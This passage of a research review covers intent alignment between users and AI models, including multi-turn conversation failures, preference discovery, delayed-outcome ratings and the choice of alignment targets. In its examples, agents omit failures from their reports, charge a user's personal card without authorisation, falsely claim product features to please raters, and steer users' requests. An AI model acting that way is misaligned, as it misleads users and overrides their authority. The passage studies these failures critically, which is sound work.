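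The review covers research prototypes for open-ended creative work, so commercial products may differ.

### Training a model to help people discover what they want

An interface can display options, but the model still has to offer them at the right time. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains models to do this by using simulated users whose intentions become more specific during the conversation.

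Each simulated user has a tree of requirements. For example, someone who wants a poem with "an animal" in it may have "a pet" on the next level and "a cat" below that. At first the user can only talk about the animal. If the model writes about a dog or asks about pets, the user discovers "a pet" and can mention it from then on. Options that are close but wrong also help, because seeing enough of them can move the user towards the right requirement. After each reply, the model receives

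reward = number of newly discovered requirements − penalty for excessive length,

where the penalty is at most 1. Kim and colleagues built the trees by having a language model list the requirements that an existing story, article or drawing satisfied, and then make them gradually more general.

The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. On creative writing, the best trained version of Qwen scored 45.2% for discovering requirements, compared with 35.2% for the original model and 39.0% for the original model with instructions to help users explore. The same instructions made Llama slightly worse because it mostly asked clarifying questions, which the simulated users couldn't yet answer. Before training, Qwen nearly always revised a single draft, even when the user's feedback was too vague to identify what was wrong with it.

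The results with real people were much less clear. Kim and colleagues gave 75 people a short writing task with one of three versions of Qwen. Among those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the original with instructions. If each group had 25 people, as these percentages suggest, the trained version led the original by one person. Some participants felt that the trained version anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming or too alike.

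Only four of the 75 conversations contained a genuine change of mind, which supports the method's assumption that requirements become more specific but don't reverse. But the participants were doing a task of about 15 minutes for a small payment, and people probably change their minds more often about things they will have to live with.

### When users can't say what is wrong

Seeing a bad result doesn't always help people ask for a better one. Kim and colleagues describe someone who asks for a personal essay and gets a draft in a neutral, formal tone. The draft feels wrong, but the person can't tell why. They ask for "a unique tone" but can't say which. The next draft is too emotional, and the one after that is too distant. It becomes clear only after several more attempts that the essay should reveal something personal while remaining restrained.

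People may also be looking at the wrong kind of result. The mathematicians in the AlphaEvolve study learned little from programs of over a thousand lines, many of which they couldn't easily read. They judged progress from charts, pictures of the mathematical objects and the objects themselves. A non-programmer has the same difficulty with an app written by an agent. They can tell that a button does the wrong thing, but they can't see the assumption in the code that caused it.

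Even a clear correction can go wrong if users don't know what they can change or what else will change with it. One mathematician admitted learning only the day before that users could edit an experiment by hand. Another found that asking the assistant to update one function sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code. After a few experiences like that, users may reasonably decide not to correct small faults.

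### When the model loses track

Revising a request over several turns also makes models less accurate. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* introduced the standard test for this in 2025. The test splits a complete request into pieces and reveals at most one per turn. In one problem, a boy can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A model that answers before the turn that mentions the melting will say three hours. The correct answer is five, so the model has to abandon a calculation it has already written down.

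Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39% when the information came in pieces over several messages. When the models got the same pieces in a single message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting up the information caused little of the drop. The models could often still do the tasks on a good run, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. They tended to answer too early and then rely on their own wrong answers.

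The problem persists in newer models. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, found a drop in all five models they tested, ranging from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for the much smaller Qwen3-14B. To test whether the models' own replies caused the drop, they replaced each earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only slightly, from 55.0 to 57.7. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, 51% of the failures became successes and 15% of the successes became failures, though some of these answers would have changed on any second attempt. The change helped most on tasks where the model had to call software functions. Removing every reply is too crude a remedy, though, since it hurt on programming tasks, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful code.

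Starting a new conversation with a complete request seems to work better than continuing the old one. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o averaged 59% on four tasks when it received the information in pieces. Repeating all the information at the end of the same conversation raised the average to 77%, while giving it all at once in a new conversation raised it to 91%.

Adding details is also the easiest kind of change. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations in which the user also revises details or switches to a related task, for example from finding a restaurant to booking one. By the end of every conversation, the user wants the same thing as in the original test problem, so the original answer still applies. The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy.

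| Changes during the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, everything stated at once | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Two additions | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Two revisions | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Two switches of task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| Two of each | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 handled additions and revisions well in maths but had more trouble when the task itself changed. The search and software tests used only 100 and 50 problems, respectively, which may be why their results don't always get worse as changes accumulate. For database queries, Tack and colleagues also tried restating everything the user currently wanted at each turn. After task switches, this raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% for a single complete request. Restating the user's current intent therefore helps,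 but the earlier conversation still seems to interfere.

A third test had much worse results. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.2's score fell from 92.7% to 48.5% when requests came in pieces. They argue that bigger models can't solve this because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intent, but the user has normally stated every requirement by the end. When Liu and colleagues had another model rewrite the conversation as one clear request, GPT-5.2 recovered to 72.6%, so much of the information must have been there. GPT-5.5's maths results also suggest that newer models can get much better at this. The size of the drop seems to depend heavily on how the simulated user talks and on the test settings.

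Training may also help. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used models' own answers to fully specified requests to train them to respond when the same information arrives in pieces. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters regained 92–100% of their performance on fully specified requests. Large commercial models may already receive similar training, but none of these tests included a model from the GPT-6 series.

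People who discover requirements as they go also need each revision to preserve what was already right. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six mostly older models over eight rounds of programming requests. Depending on the model, 40–73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier. A user who checks only the newest change will miss most of these losses, and later rounds rarely repaired them. If each of the seven later requests were equally likely to break something, a 7–17% chance per request would produce these totals, but the damage was concentrated in certain requests, such as those to handle errors.

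All of these tests give the simulated user a complete goal from the start. They measure whether a model can follow a goal that is revealed or revised, but not the harder case where the user forms the goal partly by seeing the model's drafts.

### When the report leaves out a problem

Users often judge an agent's work by its report, so a report that leaves out what went wrong can mislead someone who is still deciding what they want. Suppose the agent can't open the website of a hotel on the coast and recommends one in the city instead. If it doesn't mention that the page failed to load, the daughter may conclude that the coast has nothing suitable and stop wanting to stay there.

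### Discovery or influence?

A more general objection is that the options create a preference rather than reveal one. Ram and colleagues warn of *induced intents*, in which people mistake the system's suggestion for their own idea. Kim and colleagues leave this out of their simulation by design. They fix each simulated user's tree in advance, so the model can only uncover preferences the user was already disposed to have. Real people have no such tree to check against, so if developers used the same reward with them, a model would score just as well for creating a preference as for uncovering one.

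In *Intention Is All You Need* (2024), Advait Sarkar disputes the idea that generative AI simply carries out people's intentions. He cites studies in which people who used it produced more similar work, an effect he calls "mechanised convergence". He also argues that forming an intention is hard, and that constraints and resistant materials can help, as drawing Nielsen's space suit by hand would have done. The evidence of convergence is less decisive, because Castro and colleagues' model produces convergence without any change in tastes. Similar results alone therefore don't prove that people have come to want similar things.

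*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) gives more direct evidence that AI suggestions can change people's minds. The researchers had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The experiment tested opinions about society rather than holiday choices, and its assistant was deliberately biased. Still, people usually have firmer views on social media than on two seaside towns they have never visited, so I expect suggestions to affect their views of the towns at least as much.

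An experiment could separate discovery from influence by changing what people see first. Researchers would randomly show half the participants coastal trips first and the other half city trips first, then let everyone look through the same full set before choosing. If people are only discovering preferences they already had, the order should make no difference. Suppose 70% choose the coast when they see it first and 50% choose it when they see the city first. The order then changed the choice of at least 20% of people, and as many as 80% if some were drawn to whatever they saw first and others reacted against it. Equal percentages wouldn't rule out influence, since these two effects could cancel out.

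The order might also affect choices without affecting preferences, because people may take the first trip that is good enough. The researchers could check for this by offering participants a free swap a week later. People who had settled would often accept, while people whose preferences had changed would tend to keep their choice. The researchers could also test for induced intent in the strict sense by asking participants where the idea came from and comparing their answers with the record.

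Influence isn't always a problem. A runner who learns about carbon-fibre plates from a shopping agent and then wants them has learned a relevant fact, and would probably want them too if a friend had mentioned them. It is different if a booking agent shows certain hotels because they pay commission. One way to distinguish the two cases is to tell people how the system chose the options and see whether they still want the same thing.

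Nobody can run the randomised experiment on the daughter alone, because she can only see the harbour for the first time once. Before she pays, though, the agent could show her a good option it had left out and ask whether she would switch. It could also record who suggested what. CoExploreDS, a design tool in Ram and colleagues' review, does this by marking which parts of an idea came from the user and which from the system. The daughter could then see that "by the sea" was her idea and "a hotel with a spa" was the agent's.

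## What a human-centred account of intent alignment requires

One way to find out what a system should do for its user is to watch a person do the same job. In *Beyond Prompts*, Kim and colleagues studied four pairs of people, each made up of a user and an assistant. Each user worked on one task twice, for up to 15 minutes each time, once with GPT-4 in ChatGPT and once with the human assistant, who could also consult GPT-4. Two pairs chose gifts for family or friends, and the other two worked on learning web development.

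The human assistants asked for background, examples and the reasons behind what the user had said. When they consulted GPT-4, they passed on only the suggestions that seemed to fit, a few at a time, and asked which ones the user liked. GPT-4 on its own waited for prompts and tended to answer with long lists. Users told a human assistant what was wrong with a suggestion and why, interrupted to ask about things they didn't understand, and volunteered more background. With GPT-4, they mostly picked the items they liked and ignored the rest, which gave it little information to work with.

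The study had only four users, so one unusually curious assistant could account for much of this. Users could also speak to the human assistant but had to type to GPT-4, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that voice may explain much of the interrupting and feedback. Because the human assistants also had GPT-4, the study compares GPT-4 alone with GPT-4 plus a person. It was an initial analysis of transcripts and interviews and did not measure whether anyone ended up with better gifts.

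It also describes a chatbot from early 2024, and some of the differences have since narrowed. Many assistants now hold spoken conversations that users can interrupt, and developers often interrupt and correct their coding agents. But models still rarely ask questions and lose track of requirements that users give over several messages.

### Agreeing on the task, the process and the result

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) divides alignment into three parts, using the example of a user who types "Write a TODO app". *Specification alignment* is agreement on what to produce. The assistant might reply that it will write an app in JavaScript and HTML that lets people add and delete items, and the user can correct this. *Process alignment* is agreement on how to produce it, such as which code libraries to use. *Evaluation alignment* means helping the user judge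 the result, for example by running the app in a safe test environment.

Users who ask for an outcome often care about parts of the process too. They may not want their files to leave their computer, or they may want to write some of the code themselves to learn. They don't need to follow everything the model does, though. In one spreadsheet tool that Terry and colleagues describe, a model writes code and the tool translates it into plain-language steps. The user edits the steps, and the model writes new code from them.

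The user and the system don't always have to agree before the work starts, because correcting a draft can be quicker than correcting a description. Terry and colleagues make an exception for actions that are expensive, unsafe or impossible to undo, where the user should first be able to check how the system has interpreted the request. They also distinguish checking a result from understanding it. The daughter can check that a hotel costs less than £600 without knowing why the agent chose it, but a novice programmer may need an explanation of an app even when it plainly works.

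All three parts can succeed and the result can still be wrong, because the user and the AI can agree on a mistake. If the daughter confirms the wrong anniversary date, she can approve the method, check every booking against that date and still miss the anniversary. Terry and colleagues limit their account to a user working directly with an AI towards a specific goal. Finding out what neither the user nor the AI knows is an additional task.

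### People adapt to systems too

A system can also help its user by correcting what they expect of it. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviewed over 400 papers and found that research often treated alignment as a one-way process of fitting AI to people. Its concept of *bidirectional* alignment also includes how people adjust to AI, including learning to understand, criticise and work with it.

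Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, add two parts to Terry and colleagues' three: what an agent should carry forward from past use, and how people update their trust and expectations. They imagine a traveller who tells a booking agent that a less convenient airport is fine if it saves at least $100. If the agent saves this rule and the traveller keeps accepting the results, a decision about one trip may govern all later trips, even when a short journey to the airport matters more. The traveller may also wrongly assume that the agent has saved the rule. The agent can prevent both mistakes by saying whether the preference applies only to this booking.

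Aligning people with AI can sound like asking them to put up with bad software. Long and Chilton reply that adapting isn't an improvement in itself, and that what matters is whether people's expectations fit what the system can do. This only partly answers the objection. Suppose the daughter likes small guesthouses, but the agent rarely finds any, so she stops asking for them. Her expectations are now accurate and her requests match the results better, yet she gets less of what she wanted. To detect this, researchers would need a record of what she wanted before she adapted.

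### Six requirements and how to measure them

Terry and colleagues' three parts describe where agreement is needed. The table lists six requirements that researchers could test, based on those parts and the problems they leave out.

| Requirement | A way to measure it |
| --- | --- |
| Allow for unfinished intent | Ask users beforehand which details they have decided, then count how often the system treats an undecided detail as settled, or a settled one as open |
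| Don't put the heaviest burden on the least fluent | Show people with different writing skills the same goal in pictures, then compare their success and the time they need |
| Let users see and change the system's reading | Plant a wrong reading and count how many users fix it, then check that the fix changes the right part of the result and nothing else |
| Keep users checking results | Plant faults, then compare how often users accept faulty and correct results |
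| Separate authority to act from guesses about wishes | Give the agent a tempting step that nobody has authorised, and count how often it takes it; also count needless stops |
| Judge success by what users endorse after using the result | Compare ratings at delivery with ratings after use, and count regrets |

If we allow for unfinished intent, developers could blame any failure on a user who hadn't made up their mind. Researchers therefore need to distinguish people who change what they want from people who repeat what they have already said. Kim, Son and colleagues (2025) did this in *IntentFlow*, where 12 people wrote for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat interface and 20 minutes with a tool called IntentFlow. IntentFlow listed the requirements it had found in the user's prompt, let the user edit them, and linked them to the text it had written. The table shows the average number of times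 each user did four things.

| Action | Chat interface | IntentFlow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added a requirement | 4.42 | 3.75 |
| Adjusted a requirement | 1.17 | 4.50 |
| Deleted a requirement | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Restated a requirement the system had got wrong | 4.33 | 0.50 |

The totals were almost the same, about 10 actions with each tool, so counting revisions alone would have shown no benefit. But more than two fifths of the actions with the chat interface were repairs, while nearly half of those with IntentFlow were adjustments. The study was small and IntentFlow combined several features, so it doesn't show which of them helped. The study's way of sorting actions would still be useful in larger studies.

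The fluency requirement is reasonable even though people who explain themselves well have always got better service, from builders and doctors as much as from software, because a system can narrow the gap by accepting photographs, speech or a choice between examples. Average success rates can hide a failure to narrow it. If a new interface raises success from 80% to 90% for fluent writers and from 50% to 52% for everyone else, the average rises but the gap widens from 30 percentage points to 38. Having the system guess more for people who write little isn't a good solution, because the results will reflect the typical user's taste instead of their own.

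Users won't read through hundreds of an agent's decisions, but the system can keep the display of its reading short by leaving out details on which any choice would do. A more serious worry is that the displayed reading may not be the one the system acts on, so the test includes a correction. If the daughter changes "quiet hotel" to "lively hotel", the hotel should change but the trains should not. One participant in the *IntentFlow* study complained that in the chat interface, asking for a change to one part changed the whole text.

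People should keep checking a system's work, but not all of it, since they delegate partly to avoid checking. The amount should depend on how often the system is wrong and how serious a mistake would be. Systems can also make checking easier. Long and Chilton contrast the message "Your flight is confirmed" with one that gives the price and says that the flight lands 30 minutes after the traveller's deadline. Researchers should report how often people accept correct answers and how often they accept faulty ones, because the difference between the two rates can stay about the same while people accept more faulty answers, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

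The case for separating what a user has authorised from what they want is clearest when the user likes the result. In another of Long and Chilton's examples, someone asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent charges the user's personal card, saved on the booking page, and reports only that the flight is booked. Wanting the flight didn't mean the user had agreed to pay for it. The usual objection to requiring approval is that constant requests teach people to click "yes" without reading. Permissions granted in advance, such as £50 for refundable deposits, reduce the number of requests, but they should have an expiry as well as a limit. If the user says "use my card this time", the permission should end with that booking. Counting needless stops when evaluating an agent prevents it from scoring well by refusing to do anything.

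### Endorsement after use

Ratings given at delivery can miss a great deal. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a small shopping chatbot, using a language model to play the customer and rate the conversations. The model rated one version's conversations as soon as they ended, and the other's after receiving some information about how the purchase had turned out. The team then recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again once buyers knew whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

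| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating at once (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots did equally well on the first rating. In one of the team's examples, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Each shopper in the experiment had a definite requirement, so the second rating largely reflected a matter of fact. A rating of the anniversary weekend would also depend on the weather, and researchers would need many trips to average that out.

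People can also keep endorsing something that has harmed them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got more approval than average.

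Sharma and colleagues also found evidence of actual harm. In about 50 cases, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, users came to believe conspiracy theories or other false stories that Claude had supported, and most still believed them. Asking users later would reveal the first problem but not the second. A user's later endorsement is therefore better evidence than a rating given on delivery only if the user knows the relevant facts. Even then, the system may have induced the preference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) therefore calls for testing systems' long-term effects on people's judgement as well as users' immediate satisfaction.

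### When two requirements conflict

Showing users how the system interpreted their request can put a heavier burden on people who find reading and writing hard. Suppose an agent lists 20 assumptions, one of them wrong. A fluent reader checks the list in one minute and has an 80% chance of spotting the mistake, while someone who reads with difficulty takes four minutes and has a 40% chance. Without the list, both would have received the wrong result. With it, 20% of fluent readers and 60% of the others still miss the mistake. Both groups are better off, but the list has created a 40-point gap between them.

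The agent could instead read out the three assumptions that would do the most harm if they were wrong, or show a photograph of the hotel. This would probably narrow the gap, but the agent would be deciding what to leave out, and it is unlikely to read out an assumption it has no reason to doubt, such as the date of the anniversary. The full list should therefore stay available to anyone who wants it, including a relative who is helping. If designers can't close the gap, a list that helps both groups unequally still seems better than no list.

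### Intentions, interests and values

A system could meet all six requirements and still have the wrong target. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system. To see how these targets differ, suppose a man tells an agent, "Hold me a table at three steakhouses on Friday, and I'll pick one on the day."

| Target | What the agent might do | An objection from Gabriel |
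| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Book three tables, at any hour | Following words literally can defeat their purpose |
| Expressed intentions | Book three tables for two at dinner time, because he is taking a client | People can intend foolish, misinformed or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | Book only the steakhouse he always ends up choosing | People choose things that harm them, and those who have had little may learn to want little |
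| Informed preferences | Leave out the one that has just failed a hygiene inspection | A well-informed person can still want to hurt someone |
| Interests | Suggest a fish restaurant, because his doctor has told him to eat less red meat | Something can be in his interest without his having a right to it |
| Values | Book one table, so that two restaurants don't lose customers | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

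Gabriel favours values, partly because moral principles can combine the other targets. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle lets people act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. An AI system that followed it would take directions from its user within that limit. Gabriel doesn't expect everyone to agree on the true moral theory, and argues that the task is to find fair principles that people with different beliefs can endorse.

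Closing the specification gap already involves more than expressed intentions. The owner of the online shop never intended to prevent double charges, but he would have wanted to if he had read the logs. An agent that finds this out is serving his informed preferences, but not necessarily his interests in Gabriel's sense. The payment module must charge only once to do what the owner wants it for, whereas the man with the client may not want anything that a fish restaurant would provide.

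### The case against preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences of any sort are the wrong standard. People form preferences from their values and reasons, which are more fundamental. Some options also can't be ranked. Someone deciding between a job abroad and staying near an ill parent may prefer neither, without being indifferent. Preferences also change, sometimes through reflection and sometimes through addiction or a lack of opportunities, and a rule to satisfy preferences doesn't determine which of these changes an assistant should support.

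They also describe a problem with agents that handle many kinds of request. Suppose an agent's reward is R(s, c), where c is the user's current request and s is the state of the world, and the agent tries to maximise the total

R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(sₙ, cₙ).

If the system averages 0.9 on requests for chain hotels and 0.6 on requests for guesthouses, it gains 0.3 whenever it persuades the daughter to ask for a chain hotel instead. It could satisfy every request she makes and still work against her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building agents that rank outcomes within a request but do not prefer one request to another. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

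Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' alternative standard is what a good assistant would do. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, puts a person's values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and respects other people. They argue that views about good assistants concern a different question from preferences, in response to the objection that these views are just more preferences. For example, a rater can say that an answer follows the instructions without meaning that they would enjoy reading it.

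The argument is strongest for an assistant that works for someone over many years and in every part of their life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people can usually weigh one consideration against another in narrow decisions, such as travel planning. The standard of a good assistant is also vague, and they leave society to decide what it includes. Whatever society decides, a good assistant will still have to find out what the user wants.

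### Requests that harm someone

Users can want things that are bad for them, either because they lack information or because they accept the harm. The man who doesn't know about the hygiene inspection lacks information, and telling him solves the problem. If he knows his doctor's advice and wants a steak anyway, more information won't change much, and the decision seems to be his. Sharma and colleagues make an exception for people in an acute crisis, whose immediate safety should come before concern for their independence.

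When a request would hurt other people, the user's consent isn't enough to justify carrying it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an assistant might try to dissuade someone who is acting in anger, and might refuse to harm others directly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks more generally whether developers should consider only the user, or also the preferences, goals and well-being of others.

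Most such conflicts are less dramatic. Suppose the daughter's family shares one assistant, which has a record of her father's bad knee because it booked his physiotherapy. She would want to know about the knee, but he has chosen not to tell her. The assistant can book a suitable step-free room without giving the reason. If she asks directly whether he can manage stairs, the assistant can no longer satisfy them both. It should decline to discuss his health, without lying about it, and suggest that she ask him. Her plan may be worse, but requesting a weekend away doesn't entitle her to his medical information.

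### Requests made for a group

A shared assistant may also have to plan a trip for everyone. Suppose the four family members each rate two weekends from 0 to 10.

| Weekend | Mother | Father | Daughter | Brother | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hill walking | 10 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 28 |
| Harbour town | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

Adding up the scores favours hill walking, which would be miserable for the father. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives some support to adding. If the AI and all the people involved satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice and share the same beliefs, and the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, its ranking must come from a weighted sum

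U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. Doubling the father's weight changes the totals to 29 and 30, so the harbour wins.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss other rules, such as giving priority to the people most affected or a veto to someone with a strong claim. Adding up scores also rewards exaggeration. If the brother knows how the assistant decides, he can rate his favourite 10 and the other 0. The family might do better to agree on a principle before seeing the options, for example that nobody should have to go on a trip they aren't fit for. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) makes a similar case for society as a whole. It observes that research has mostly aimed to align AI with a single operator, and argues that people need to agree on principles to keep some from imposing their views on the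 rest.

A fair vote among an AI system's users can still leave out the people most affected by what it does. For example, when a manager asks an agent for the cheapest possible staff rota, the manager is the only user, but the staff have to work the shifts.

### The case for following the user

People who think AI should follow the user's intent can accept limits that protect others and still object to a system that acts on its own view of what is good for the user. Gabriel favours aligning AI with values, but would still leave people considerable room to direct it as they intend. Sharma and colleagues, who documented the harm that compliant answers can do, also warn that replacing users' value judgements with the AI's own risks disempowering them, even when the aim is to help them. Some users say they want a system to do as they ask. In *Frontend Diffusion* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025),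 13 junior researchers and designers made personal websites with an AI tool, and one of them liked that it wasn't going to "second guess me".

Another argument is that users can correct a mistaken reading of their intent more easily than a mistaken view of their interests. If the agent wrongly thinks that the daughter wants a city break, she can correct it, since she is the best authority on what she wants. But if it thinks that a city break would be good for her, telling it that she doesn't want one does little to show that it is wrong. Scale also matters, because a friend with strong opinions about diet affects only a few people, while a model could press the same opinions on millions, and any mistake would affect them all in the same direction.

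This defence is persuasive when the downsides of a choice fall mainly on a user who understands them. It is weaker when the user has the facts wrong or the choice harms someone else. The agent should tell the man about the failed inspection, since he would almost certainly want to know, and book the steakhouse if he still wants it. It shouldn't steer him towards fish unless he has asked for help with his diet. Holding three tables is a harder case because the harm falls on the restaurants. The agent could reasonably compromise by telling each restaurant that the booking is provisional and letting it decide whether to hold the table.
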